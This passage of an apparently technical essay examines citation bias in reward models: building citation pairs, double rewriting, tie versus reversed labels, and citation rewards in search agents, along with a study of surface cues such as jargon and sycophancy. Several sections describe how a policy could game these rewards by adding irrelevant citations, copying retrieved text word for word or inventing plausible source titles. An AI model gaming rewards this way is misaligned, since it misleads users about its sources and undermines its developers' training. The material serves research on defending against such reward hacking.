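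Swapping and falsifying have a similar problem, because the edited copy always has the worse source. One proposed way to break this link between editing and worse sources is to include some harmless edits, such as replacing the Britannica entry on Bush with another encyclopaedia's. Another is to start from answers in which a language model cited an irrelevant or invented source without being prompted to, and correct the citations, so that the edited copy has the better source.

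### Differences that come with a citation

Length is the most obvious of these. The Bush answer has twelve words and its citation has five, so the cited copy is over 40% longer. A reward model that favors longer answers would score the cited copy higher even if citations themselves had no effect. In training, the model could also offset a citation bonus with a penalty on length, much as it could with a penalty on traces of editing.

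A third copy can control for this by replacing the citation with filler of the same length, such as "(to answer the question directly)". Naboulsi's length-matched prompt served the same purpose for whole answers. Suppose the plain copy scores 0.4, the filler copy 0.5 and the cited copy 1.2. The extra words then account for 0.1 of the difference and the citation for the remaining 0.7. But filler isn't neutral. If the reward model penalizes padding and gives the filler copy 0.3, the same subtraction attributes 0.9 to the citation. Trying several fillers and comparing the cited copy with both the plain and filler copies is safer. For training, the developer could pair some cited copies with filler copies instead of plain ones, so that the reward model can't use length to identify the cited copy.

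Phrases that refer to a source are harder to remove than citation markers. Deleting "[4]" from "A large trial found that the drug lowers blood pressure [4]" leaves a sentence that still appeals to a study. Deleting "A large trial found that" as well turns a report of one result into a flat statement, which is a stronger claim than the cited copy makes. It may be best to remove the phrase from both copies, so that both say "The drug lowers blood pressure" and only one has the reference. If this would make the statement false or too strong, as with "Smith argues that", the pair should be discarded.

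A citation can also contain facts. The title "George W. Bush" repeats the answer, and a title like "George W. Bush, president from 2001 to 2009" would confirm the date. A reward model could reasonably give a higher score to a text with more relevant information, and this would look like a preference for citations. To avoid this, the developer can use shorter references, such as "(Encyclopaedia Britannica)", or add the same fact to the uncited copy as "(president from 2001 to 2009)".

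The fourth difference is how confident the answer sounds, as in the pairs that Yin and colleagues made. They had a language model add one or two invented citations and academic jargon to 500 wrong answers, and make the correct answers plainer or less certain. In the correct answer of the Wakefield pair, the writer believes there is no link between the vaccine and autism but isn't totally sure. When three LLM judges had to pick the correct answer, Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 78.8% of cases, gpt-oss-120b in 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B in 51.0%.

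Citations may have caused many of these errors, but jargon and hesitant wording could have contributed. In a second set of pairs from the same study, the wrong answers sounded certain, the correct ones sounded hesitant, and neither had citations. All three judges were right at least 92% of the time on these pairs, so confidence alone probably doesn't explain the errors, and citations and jargon remain possible causes. When Xu and colleagues inserted citations without changing the prose, the average score from Llama-3.1-8B went from 5.84 to 5.86 on a ten-point scale. This comparison doesn't prove that jargon was responsible, because the judges, questions and measures all differ, and an average can hide larger effects in both directions.

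Yin and colleagues wanted to know whether warning a judge about a bias would improve its choices, so it didn't matter much which part of the edit misled the judge. It would matter in training, because a reward model could learn to prefer the correct answers in these pairs by penalizing technical vocabulary or rewarding "not totally sure".

### Rewriting twice

When a citation is part of a sentence's grammar, a language model may have to rewrite the sentence. RATE measures a feature's effect on a reward model's score even though such rewrites are imperfect. Reber and colleagues compare one rewrite with a second rewrite that reverses it, rather than with the original.

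One of their examples is a film review that begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". They tested whether starting a review with a vowel changes a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. GPT-4o rewrote the review to start with "Great" but also corrected the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, but the typos caused the difference. GPT-4o then rewrote the rewrite to start with "It" again. This version had no typos either and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero for the vowel.

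More data wouldn't fix the estimate from single rewrites, because the errors don't average out. If the rewriting model always corrects typos, every comparison between a rewrite and an original with typos is off in the same direction. Comparing two rewrites avoids this because the model has corrected the typos in both.

For citations, write Re(y, 0) for answer y rewritten to have no citation and Re(y, 1) for y rewritten to have one. If the original has a citation, the estimated effect is

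r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)),

and if it has none, the estimate is

r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The average drop in reward when citations are removed from cited answers measures the effect of existing citations. The average gain when citations are added to uncited answers measures the effect new ones would have. The two can differ because a model may cite mainly where there is something worth citing. Averaging them, weighted by the number of cited and uncited answers, gives the effect over the whole collection.

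Reber and colleagues tested the method by adding more and more typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. The estimates from simple averages and single rewrites both drifted away from zero, while those from double rewrites stayed close to it. A second test looked at length and used a sentiment classifier instead of a reward model. Single rewrites also did fairly well there, though their error grew as longer reviews became more likely to be positive. On real reward models, simple averages gave much larger effects of length than RATE did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such averages.

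They prove that the estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that the effect of these changes on the score adds to the effect of the feature, so that a typo lowers the score by the same amount whether or not the answer has citations.

With citations, the first assumption could easily fail. Suppose a citation raises the score by 0.8, and the rewriting model also adds scholarly wording that raises it by 0.2 whenever it adds a citation. The plain Bush answer then goes from 0.4 to 1.4. If the second rewrite removes the citation but keeps the wording, the score falls to 0.6 and the estimate is 0.8, which is correct. If it removes both, the score falls to 0.4 and the estimate is 1.0, which is too high. So double rewriting corrects for changes the model makes to every text, but not for changes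 it makes only when it adds a citation.

After the first rewrite removes a reference, the model no longer has it and will supply a different one, possibly invented, in the second rewrite. A program should therefore store the original reference and put it back. Double rewriting is unnecessary where a rule can remove and restore a citation exactly, because the second edit returns the original text and leaves nothing to correct.

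RATE is a method for measuring reward models, not training them, but the same idea could improve the training data. Using the two rewritten copies as the pair and discarding the original would give both responses the language model's tidy style. Reber and colleagues paid only about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

### Crossing citations with right and wrong answers

The Bush pairs all start from a correct answer, but a developer also needs to know how a citation affects a wrong one. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built AuthorityBench, a benchmark whose design the developer could follow. It crosses true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, which gives four conditions of about 55,000 prompts each. Each of the 110,282 claims also appears without a citation, as a baseline. The claims cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine.

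Every citation consists of an author, a venue and a year. Khurana and colleagues put these into 40 templates that vary the citation's position and format, from "According to" at the start of a sentence to a footnote. For the fabricated citations, they drew surnames from one list and venues from a list of 480 sorted by prestige. Because the conditions are balanced, a difference between real and fabricated citations can't come from one kind appearing more often in footnotes.

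The design does not separate whether a citation is valid from whether it supports the claim. A citation counts as "real" if the publication exists, but half of the citations come from a different field than the claim, so many of the real ones must be irrelevant, which makes them swaps in the terms used here. For general-knowledge claims, Khurana and colleagues had no suitable sources, so they borrowed details from the other fields, and they flag these citations as not matching the claim.

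AuthorityBench also measures hallucination, not reward scores. Khurana and colleagues gave the prompts to seven language models and had another model judge whether each reply contained a hallucination. The hallucination rate was 3 to 22 percentage points higher for true claims with a fabricated citation than for true claims without any citation. Real citations also raised the rate in six of the seven models. The position and format of the citation changed the rate by 4 to 17 points depending on the model, while the prestige of the venue made almost no difference. These numbers can't be applied to reward models, but they are a reason to vary the position and format of citations in the training pairs before working on the choice of journals.

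An adaptation for reward models could use two answers about who was president in 2006, one naming Bush and one naming Bill Clinton. Each answer would appear in four versions: with no citation, a supporting source, a real but irrelevant source, and an invented source. One of the eight combinations is impossible because no accurate source supports the Clinton answer. The closest substitute is Britannica's entry on Clinton, which is real and on topic but contradicts the answer.

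Two copies of the same answer from this set form a citation pair. A Bush copy and a Clinton copy with the same citation condition form an ordinary correctness pair, which can help the reward model keep preferring the right answer while it learns to ignore citations. The plain Bush answer and the cited Clinton answer differ in both correctness and citation, so comparing their scores shows whether a citation can outweigh an error. If the plain Clinton answer scores −0.2 and the citation adds 0.8, the cited version scores 0.6, higher than the plain correct answer's 0.4.

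## Which response in a pair should be preferred

Each citation pair needs a label before a developer can train on it. The two copies of the Bush answer contain the same sentence, so the obvious label is a tie. If raters favour citations, the developer may want a stronger correction and use a reversed label, which marks the cited copy as worse. The developer can also pair answers of different quality and label the better one as preferred, whether or not it has the citation. These policies leave different citation bonuses in the reward model, and no single label suits every edit the four operators can make.

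### The loss for a tie

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss needs a winner. For a tie, the usual solution is to count the pair as half a win for each side. If d is the score of the cited copy minus the score of the plain one, this gives

tie loss = −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)].

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use this loss for the tied pairs in their training method, Crome. (Their printed formula has an extra minus sign before the tie term, which would drive tied scores apart, but their text explains that the term should bring the difference close to zero.)

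The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and the derivative of log σ(−d) is −σ(d). Adding the two and multiplying by −½ gives

gradient = −½[1 − 2σ(d)] = σ(d) − ½.

Since σ(d) always rises with d, the gradient is zero only when σ(d) = ½, which means d = 0. The gradient is positive when the cited copy scores higher and negative when the plain copy does. Training moves against the gradient, so it shrinks the gap in both cases, and d = 0 is the only minimum.

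When the gap d is 0, the tie loss is log 2, or about 0.69. At the gap of 0.8 from the Bush example, the loss is 0.77 and the gradient is 0.19. The gradient stays below ½ however large the gap is, so a single tied pair has only a moderate effect on training.

The loss for a reversed label is −log σ(−d), and its gradient is σ(d). With the same gap of 0.8, the gradient is 0.69, more than three times that of the tie. The gradient is still ½ when the two copies have equal scores, so training continues to lower the cited copy's score after the bias has gone.

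### Correcting a 65% preference

Suppose a dataset has n pairs of answers whose content is equally good, but only one answer in each pair has a citation. Raters choose the cited answer 65% of the time. The reward model can distinguish the answers only by the citation, which adds w to the score.

The gradient of the average loss on these pairs is σ(w) − 0.65, which is zero when σ(w) = 0.65. The fitted weight is therefore w = log(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62.

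Now the developer adds m tied citation pairs. Each one counts as half a win for the cited side, so the overall share of wins for citations becomes

(0.65n + 0.5m) / (n + m).

With n ties, the share is 57.5% and the weight falls to 0.30. With 3n ties, the share is 53.75% and the weight is 0.15. Ties move the share closer to 50% but never cancel the raters' votes. Even 29 ties for every rated pair would leave a weight of 0.02. Tripling the tie loss has the same effect on the weight as tripling the number of ties.

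If the developer instead adds m reversed labels, the response with citations is preferred in none of the new pairs, and its overall share is 0.65n / (n + m). The share is one half when m = 0.3n, so a fairly small number of reversed labels removes the bias. When m = n, the share falls to 32.5% and the weight to −0.73, so the reward model penalizes citations more strongly than it used to reward them.

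The remaining policy uses pairs with a real difference in content. One answer names Bush, the other names Clinton, and the Bush answer always wins. It has the citation in half of the pairs, and the Clinton answer has it in the other half. If a is the part of the score difference that comes from the content, the Bush answer leads by a + w in one half and by a − w in the other. The average gradient with respect to w is

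½[σ(a + w) − σ(a − w)],

which is again zero only at w = 0. But if the error is easy to spot and a is large, both terms are close to 1 and nearly cancel. Suppose the rest of the training data holds a at 4. Adding n such pairs then lowers the citation weight only from 0.62 to 0.57. If the answers are harder to separate and a is 1, it falls to 0.34, almost as low as with n ties.

The last column of the table shows how these weights would change a policy that initially cites a source in 20% of its answers, assuming β = 3 and answers that are otherwise alike.

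| Added to the n rated pairs | Citation weight | Policy's citation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 | 62% |
| n ties | 0.30 | 38% |
| 3n ties | 0.15 | 28% |
| 0.3n reversed labels | 0 | 20% |
| n reversed labels | −0.73 | 3% |
| n content pairs, a = 4 | 0.57 | 58% |
| n content pairs, a = 1 | 0.34 | 41% |

Reversed labels look efficient here because the example fixes the raters' preference for cited answers at 65%. If raters had chosen cited answers 55% of the time, which is closer to the estimate from the public search votes, 0.3n reversed labels would have produced a weight of −0.31. If raters had chosen them 45% of the time, the same labels would have increased an existing penalty from −0.20 to −0.64. Ties shrink the weight towards zero in every case, so they are safer when the developer doesn't know the size or direction of the bias, or when it varies between topics. Bharadwaj and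 colleagues used reversed labels against surface features such as length and jargon, after measuring the direction of the bias.

The reward model learns nothing about errors from ties, so a developer could combine them with content pairs, preferably ones whose errors are hard to spot.

### When cited answers deserved to win

Ties weaken the 65% preference but don't remove it, because the rated pairs and the tied pairs label the same kind of comparison differently. In both, the responses have equal content and only one has a citation. The reward model can't fit both sets of labels, so it learns a preference between the two.

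The outcome changes if the cited answers won because they were better. Suppose the cited answer has the more accurate content in all n pairs, and it wins 65% of the time because of that accuracy, not the citation. The rated pairs determine only the sum of the content weight a and the citation weight w, which must be 0.62. A model with a = 0 and w = 0.62 fits the votes as well as the correct model, with a = 0.62 and w = 0, and ordinary training doesn't favor the correct one.

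The two responses in a tied pair have the same content, so their scores differ only by the citation weight w, and the tie loss is smallest at w = 0. The model can then set a = 0.62 and fit both the votes and the ties as well as possible. Since a nonzero w would not improve the fit, even a small number of ties could in principle remove the citation weight, although a real network would need enough examples to learn the pattern across topics and formats.

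This depends on whether the reward model can recognize the better content. If the cited answers had more accurate figures for a vaccine's effectiveness and the underlying language model hasn't learned those figures, the reward model could use only the citation to tell which answer was right. The ties would then reduce the weight to 0.30 or 0.15, just as they did with the biased raters, and the model would predict the raters' choices less accurately. That loss may be worth accepting, because a policy can add a citation without getting the figure right.

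A developer can't tell which situation they are in from the labels alone, but might be able to from a series of training runs. They could train several reward models with increasing numbers of ties, then measure each model's citation weight and its accuracy on fresh human votes. Nobody appears to have tried this with citations. If the weight drops close to zero after a few ties and accuracy holds, the model has probably learned to detect the content that the citation stood in for. If the weight falls slowly, roughly as in the table, and accuracy falls with it, either the raters liked the citations themselves or the model can't detect what else they liked.

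All of this assumes that the tied copies have the same content. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a language model asked to paraphrase an answer may accidentally change its content, and a tie label would then train the reward model to overlook a real difference.

### Choosing a label for each operator

Two responses with the same prose can differ in quality because their citations can differ in value. Whether the pair should be labeled a tie depends on how the citations were edited.

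Adding the Britannica entry to the Bush answer makes so little difference that a tie is reasonable. Adding the entry on photosynthesis makes the answer slightly worse, because it invites the reader to trust a source that has nothing to do with the claim. The plain copy should win that comparison, and should also beat a copy that cites an invented book, because a tie would train the model to treat a false source as harmless. These labels are reversed because the citation is bad, so they would be right even if raters had no bias.

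**Removing the citation** from the Bush answer can also produce a tie. But few readers could judge a figure for a vaccine's effectiveness without a source, so a tie there would teach the reward model to ignore a missing source. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) have an LLM judge decide which sentences need a citation, and their instructions to the judge could help to sort such pairs. A sentence needs a citation if it introduces a concrete factual claim, a number, a comparison or a result, but not if it is a transition or sums up claims that already have citations. By this rule the Bush sentence would need a source, so the developer would have to make an exception for common knowledge.

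Swapping a citation of Britannica's entry on Bush for one of another encyclopaedia's entry on him is the clearest case for a tie, because the new source supports the claim equally well. Changing only the citation style is also a case for a tie. If the new citation is to Britannica's entry on photosynthesis, the original response should be preferred, because the new source doesn't support the claim.

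When the edit falsifies a citation, the original should also win. A tie between a real source and an invented one would teach the reward model to ignore whether citations are valid. The preference is less clear if the edit only misstates the publication year. The ordinary loss has no label for "slightly worse", so marking the edited copy as the loser gives a wrong year as much weight as a book that doesn't exist.

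### Ignoring presence and ignoring validity

A developer might combine these labels, marking a pair as a tie when the edit adds or removes a good citation and preferring the original when the edit introduces an irrelevant or invented source. The reward model's scores would then depend on whether a citation is valid and supports the claim, but not on whether one is present.

Each label is defensible, but together they discourage citing. An answer with no citation scores the same as one with a supporting source, and both score higher than one with a false source, so adding a citation can lower the score but never raise it. If a bad citation lowers the score by 0.5 and 30% of a policy's citations are bad, each citation lowers the policy's score by 0.15 on average, and the policy will learn to cite less.

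To encourage good citations, the reward model has to score an answer with a supporting source above the plain answer. This works only where the model can distinguish good sources from bad ones. It usually can't when the citation is a bare identifier, so it learns one average bonus for all such citations. Suppose the developer adds identifiers to plain answers and 80% of them happen to lead to supporting sources. The cited copy is preferred in those pairs, and the plain answer is preferred in the other 20%. A model that can't distinguish the identifiers will fit a weight of log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, to all of them. That bonus is more than twice the 0.62 that came from the biased raters, even though every label was correct.

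Another proposed way around this is to include equal numbers of supporting and non-supporting citations in every format. When the reward model can't distinguish the two kinds, half of the pairs contribute −log σ(w) and half contribute −log σ(−w). Their average is exactly the tie loss, so the model learns to ignore the difference between those citations. When the mismatch is visible, as with a title about photosynthesis, the model can still learn to prefer the better source.

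But even visible differences can become new surface cues. A reward model that has learned to compare titles with claims will give a high score to any title that fits the claim, and a policy can invent such a title for a book that doesn't exist. Pairs made by falsifying citations have a similar weakness. If the invented source looks normal, the reward model can identify it only by its unfamiliarity. The model may then favour famous sources and penalize genuine ones that are obscure or recent.

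For a standard reward model, it may be safer to use ties for all four operators. Some of those ties are wrong when the answers are judged on their merits. These wrong ties are acceptable only if another part of training penalizes irrelevant and invented sources.

### The lost incentive to cite well

An objection to a citation-blind reward is that it gives the policy no incentive to cite well. All four versions of the Bush answer get the same score, so training never favours Britannica over the invented book. In the idealised calculation, the policy keeps whatever citation habits it started with. Those habits could get worse if citing takes extra searches or makes answers longer and another part of the reward penalises that.

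Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, examined whether training a policy to give correct answers also teaches it to use its sources properly. They studied Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents, which are language models trained to look up information before they answer. All three started from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their developers trained them with reinforcement learning, rewarding them based on an automatic check of the final answer. R-Search also earned reward for its search steps, but no agent's reward depended on which source it cited.

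Khan and Bhuyan gave each model a question and five passages, and asked it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They then copied four words from one of the model's sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case, the base model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still available.

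This happened with the base model for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the tested sentences in three Wikipedia-based datasets, and for 2.9% in a dataset of web texts. Nothing else in the passages had changed, and the models ran without random sampling, so the planted words must have caused the citations to move.

The agents Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the base model in how often they moved their citations. The differences ranged from 1.6 percentage points lower to 4.3 points higher. A third agent, R-Search, moved its citations more often than the base model on all four datasets. Its increase of 3.0 points on the web texts was significant, but not when Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation of the altered passage anywhere in the answer.

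The study can't rule out a modest improvement. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they would probably have detected a change of about 7 points, but training could have removed a third of the base model's errors on the Wikipedia questions without producing a change that large. They also turned off the agents' own searches to give every model the same evidence, which put the agents in an unfamiliar setting. No comparison model was trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so the results can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

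The test is also narrower than a test of citation support, because it only shows whether a citation follows a few matching words. A model that cites the altered passage could arguably be obeying the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage now contains the words. Khan and Bhuyan did not check a sample by hand to see how often this interpretation was fair.

The study is evidence about citation-blind reward models only by analogy, because its agents were rewarded through answer checks, not learned scores. The agents also may not have practised citing during training. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) report in *DR Tulu* that the earlier open research agents they tested, including Search-R1, do not produce citations. Still, the result fits the objection, because rewarding correct answers did not noticeably improve how the agents cited.

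### A separate reward for citations

The best reply to the objection is to check citations with a separate component that has access to the sources. The reward model scores the content and ignores the citations, while the citation reward compares each claim with the text it cites. The policy trains on a weighted sum of the two.

Shao and colleagues built a reward of this kind for DR Tulu, an eight-billion-parameter language model that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long answers with citations. Each search returns snippets of text with identifiers, and the model attaches these identifiers to its claims. The system keeps the snippets, so an LLM judge can compare them with the answer.

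For every claim, the judge assigns two numbers. Recall is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. Precision is 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. A claim without a citation gets a precision of 1, and its recall is 0 if the judge thinks it needs a citation and 1 otherwise. The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two numbers,

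F₁ = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision),

or zero if both are zero. The complete citation reward is

citation reward = 0.6 × average F₁ + 0.4 × share of cited identifiers that match a retrieved snippet.

If the answer cites nothing, the second part is zero.

Suppose an answer makes three claims, all of which need a source. The first is that Bush was president in 2006, and the cited snippet fully supports it, so F₁ is 1. The second is that he had won re-election in 2004 with about 51% of the vote, but the cited snippet supports only the victory. Recall is 0.5 and precision is 1, so F₁ is 0.67. The third is that he left office in January 2009. The table shows how the reward depends on the citation for this last claim, assuming each citation refers to a different snippet.

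| Citation for the third claim | Average F₁ | Identifiers that match | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting snippet | 0.89 | 3 of 3 | 0.93 |
| Real but irrelevant snippet | 0.56 | 3 of 3 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.56 | 2 of 2 | 0.73 |
| Invented identifier | 0.56 | 2 of 3 | 0.60 |

Unlike a citation-blind reward model, this formula gives the policy an incentive to find a supporting source and not to invent one. In this example, it gives an irrelevant citation the same score as a missing one.

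It also rewards the presence of citations. If all three claims cited irrelevant snippets that the search had returned, the average F₁ would be zero, but every identifier would match and the reward would be 0.4. With no citations at all, the reward would be zero. DR Tulu also has a separate format reward, which gives 0.3 out of 1 for including at least one citation, whatever it refers to. A developer who trained the reward model to ignore the presence of citations and then added either of these rewards would reintroduce the same bonus.

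Zhu and colleagues adapted the formula for DeepRubric, their training method for research agents. They kept the 0.6/0.4 split, but the second part now depends on other factors besides matching identifiers. It rises with the number of different sources, up to six, and with how evenly the citations are spread through the text, and it falls when citations are attached to very short fragments.

The total reward has a maximum of 1, and the citation reward has a weight of 0.2. Support for claims can contribute up to 0.12 of this, and the matching, number and spread of citations up to 0.08. The format reward adds another 0.04 for having any citations, so a report can gain as much from the form of its citations as from what the sources say. Going from one source to six adds only about 0.013 to the total, but a policy could still learn to do it if the extra citations didn't lower its reward elsewhere.

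A possible fix, which neither study tested, is to multiply the two parts of DR Tulu's formula instead of adding them, and to count the share of matching identifiers as 1 when there are no citations. The rewards in the table would become 0.89, 0.56, 0.56 and 0.37. An answer with three irrelevant citations would get zero, the same as an answer with no citations, so citing for its own sake would no longer raise the reward.

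The developer also has to decide how much weight to give the citation reward. In the earlier example, the plain Bush answer scored 0.4 and the plain Clinton answer −0.2. Suppose the reward model ignores citations, the Clinton answer cites an irrelevant snippet, and the judge marks the uncited Bush answer as needing a source. Under DR Tulu's original formula, the Clinton answer gets a citation reward of 0.4 and the Bush answer gets none. If the weight on the citation reward is above 1.5, the incorrect Clinton answer scores higher overall. With the multiplied version, neither answer gets a citation reward, so the correct answer still scores higher.

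Access to sources doesn't prevent every kind of gaming. Shao and colleagues note that a policy can raise its citation precision by copying retrieved text word for word, and they add penalties when they find such behaviour during training. The instructions for DeepRubric's judge may encourage copying, because they describe a fully supported statement as almost identical to the snippet. The judge can also make mistakes, and it has to assess every claim in every answer the policy produces.

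During reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's citation precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5 out of 100 on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, and its citation recall rose from 51.6 to 71.6. These gains can't all be attributed to the citation reward, because the model also trained on a larger set of criteria for the content of its answers.

Shao and colleagues tested the citation reward more directly by splitting one training run at step 650 and continuing it with and without the reward until step 1,300. The average score over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. On the literature benchmark, where citation quality is part of the score, the results were 86.4 and 86.7. Both branches started from a policy that had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the comparison shows only that removing the reward at that point didn't lower these scores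 over the next 650 steps.

In the main run, they switched the citation reward off after step 650 because it had stopped improving and the judge slowed training. They switched it back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. No parallel run kept the reward on throughout, so something else may have caused the drop, but the drop is what one would expect if a policy gradually loses a skill that its reward no longer covers.

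## Training against five surface cues: Flattery, Fluff, and Fog

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the closest published experiment to training on citation pairs. They further trained four reward models on rewritten answers, usually about a thousand per cue, to reduce the credit the models gave for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. On average, the models' choices moved closer to those of human raters, but most of the improvement came from jargon and vagueness.

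### Five cues and a hundred questions for each

"Flattery, Fluff, and Fog" gives the example of a question about the health benefits of exercise. A plain answer mentions healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the jargon version uses "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". Other versions put the benefits in a numbered list, pad them out, or begin by telling the user they are right to ask. The vague version replaces a specific claim about visceral fat and diabetes with the remark that exercise "supports health". This answer contains less information, so vagueness is not only a surface cue.

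All four reward models, which have between 2 and 27 billion parameters, were trained on the Skywork collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these pairs for signs of the biases. When only one response had a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon.

They then assembled 100 test questions per cue. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models. For sycophancy the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy, and for vagueness they used questions about language-processing research. GPT-4o answered each question, then made both copies in the test pair by RATE's double rewriting. (The published instruction for taking lists out is actually the one for taking flattery out. If this is more than a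 printing error, some of the "plain" copies may still have lists.)

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were online participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, except for the vagueness pairs, which three of the researchers judged because the questions needed technical knowledge.

### Skew and miscalibration

For pair i, let Δsᵢ be the score of the response with the cue minus the score of the response without it. Let hᵢ be 1 if most raters preferred the response with the cue, and 0 otherwise. With N pairs, the two measures are

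skew rate = (1/N) Σ 1[Δsᵢ > 0]

miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |1[Δsᵢ > 0] − hᵢ|

where 1[Δsᵢ > 0] equals 1 if the model prefers the response with the cue and 0 if it doesn't. The skew rate is how often the model prefers the cue, and the miscalibration rate is how often it disagrees with the majority of raters. The human skew rate is the average of hᵢ.

A model can match the human skew rate and still be badly miscalibrated. Suppose that, out of ten pairs, raters prefer the jargon version in pairs 1 and 2, and the model prefers it in pairs 3 and 4. Both skew rates are 20%, but the model and the raters disagree on four pairs, so the miscalibration rate is 40%.

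The skew rate also ignores the size of the score difference. Suppose each rater has a 65% chance of choosing the cited copy of any answer. A majority of three will then choose it in about 72% of pairs. A reward model that predicts individual votes perfectly will score the cited copy 0.62 higher every time, so its skew rate is 100%. It looks far more biased than the raters, although it has only learned their preference accurately. A perfectly invariant model has a skew rate of zero because no difference is above zero, but a model with tiny random differences has a rate of about 50%. A test for citations should therefore also report the average score difference.

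The human votes are an unreliable standard for some cues. For length, 89 pairs remained after the researchers removed ties and split votes, and the reported agreement of 71.9% implies that the raters were unanimous on only 14 of them, or about 16%. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous 25% of the time. Agreement was much higher for vagueness, with unanimous votes on 56 of 98 pairs, but those raters were running the study and presumably recognized the cue.

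Before the extra training, the reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, against 20.9% for the raters, and the longer version in 60.1%, against 33.7%. The models chose the version with more structure in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as the raters did. They favoured sycophantic answers slightly less often than the raters did.

### Making the reversed pairs

To make the training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues selected the Skywork pairs in which neither response had the cue. GPT-4o labelled the responses for lists, jargon and vagueness. For length, they counted the longer response in a pair as having the cue, which taken literally would leave only pairs of equal length. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected response to add the cue, and the new pair paired this rewrite with the original preferred response, which was still labelled as preferred.

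These pairs have reversed labels, but their responses also differ in content, because the winner was already better before GPT-4o modified the loser. If the winner leads by a on content and the cue adds w to the loser's score, the loss is −log σ(a − w), and its gradient with respect to w is σ(w − a). With a = 2 and w = 0.8, the gradient is 0.23, compared with 0.69 for a reversed label on responses with the same content (a = 0). The reward models had probably already learned to score many of these winners higher, since the pairs came from their own training data. Such pairs would lower the value of the cue only slightly, though no pair would raise it.

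The rewritten response also loses every time, so a model could learn to penalize GPT-4o's style along with the cue. The risk is realistic, since Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* that strong reward models are biased toward the styles of particular language models. Because GPT-4o rewrote both copies in each test pair, the test can't reveal a general penalty on its style, but such a penalty also can't explain the fall in skew.

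A model trained only on artificial pairs may get worse at judging ordinary ones. To guard against this, the researchers added Chatbot Arena examples for two of the cues, chosen so that the cue appeared about as often as in the original training data. The table gives the number of pairs and the resulting changes in percentage points, averaged over the four reward models, with 95% confidence intervals.

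| Cue | Rewritten + ordinary pairs | Change in skew rate | Change in miscalibration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,000 + 0 | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | 750 + 250 | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | 750 + 250 | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | 500 + 0 | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | 1,000 + 0 | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

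### What changed

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' and the raters' skew rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The intervals are wide because each test had at most 100 pairs. They were also calculated as if the results before and after training came from separate samples. Both sets of results used the same pairs, so a paired analysis might have narrowed the intervals.

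Miscalibration rose for lists (from 12.6% to 17.3%) and sycophancy (from 40.6% to 44.4%), though neither rise was statistically significant. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to over-correction. The models had matched the raters' preference for lists and already had a weaker preference for flattery than the raters did, but training on reversed labels lowered both preferences further.

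The training seems mostly to have taught the models to choose jargon and length less often, rather than to recognize when people prefer them. If a model with skew rate m chose the jargon version in a random set of pairs, it would disagree with raters whose skew rate is h in m(1 − h) + (1 − m)h of the pairs. With h at 20.9%, lowering m from 47.5% to 21.7% would reduce disagreement by 15 percentage points, even if the model got no better at recognizing which technical answers people like. The actual reduction was 17 points. For length, the same calculation predicts a reduction of 5 points, and the actual reduction was 3.4.

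A model that always rejected jargon would disagree with the raters in only 20.9% of pairs, while the trained models still disagreed in about a third. A model can therefore achieve low miscalibration by always rejecting a cue that raters usually dislike.

The researchers checked for wider damage with RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher in areas such as chat, safety and reasoning. The average scores hardly changed. The researchers acknowledge that this is a coarse measure, and they didn't train a policy on the corrected scores to see what behavior it would learn.

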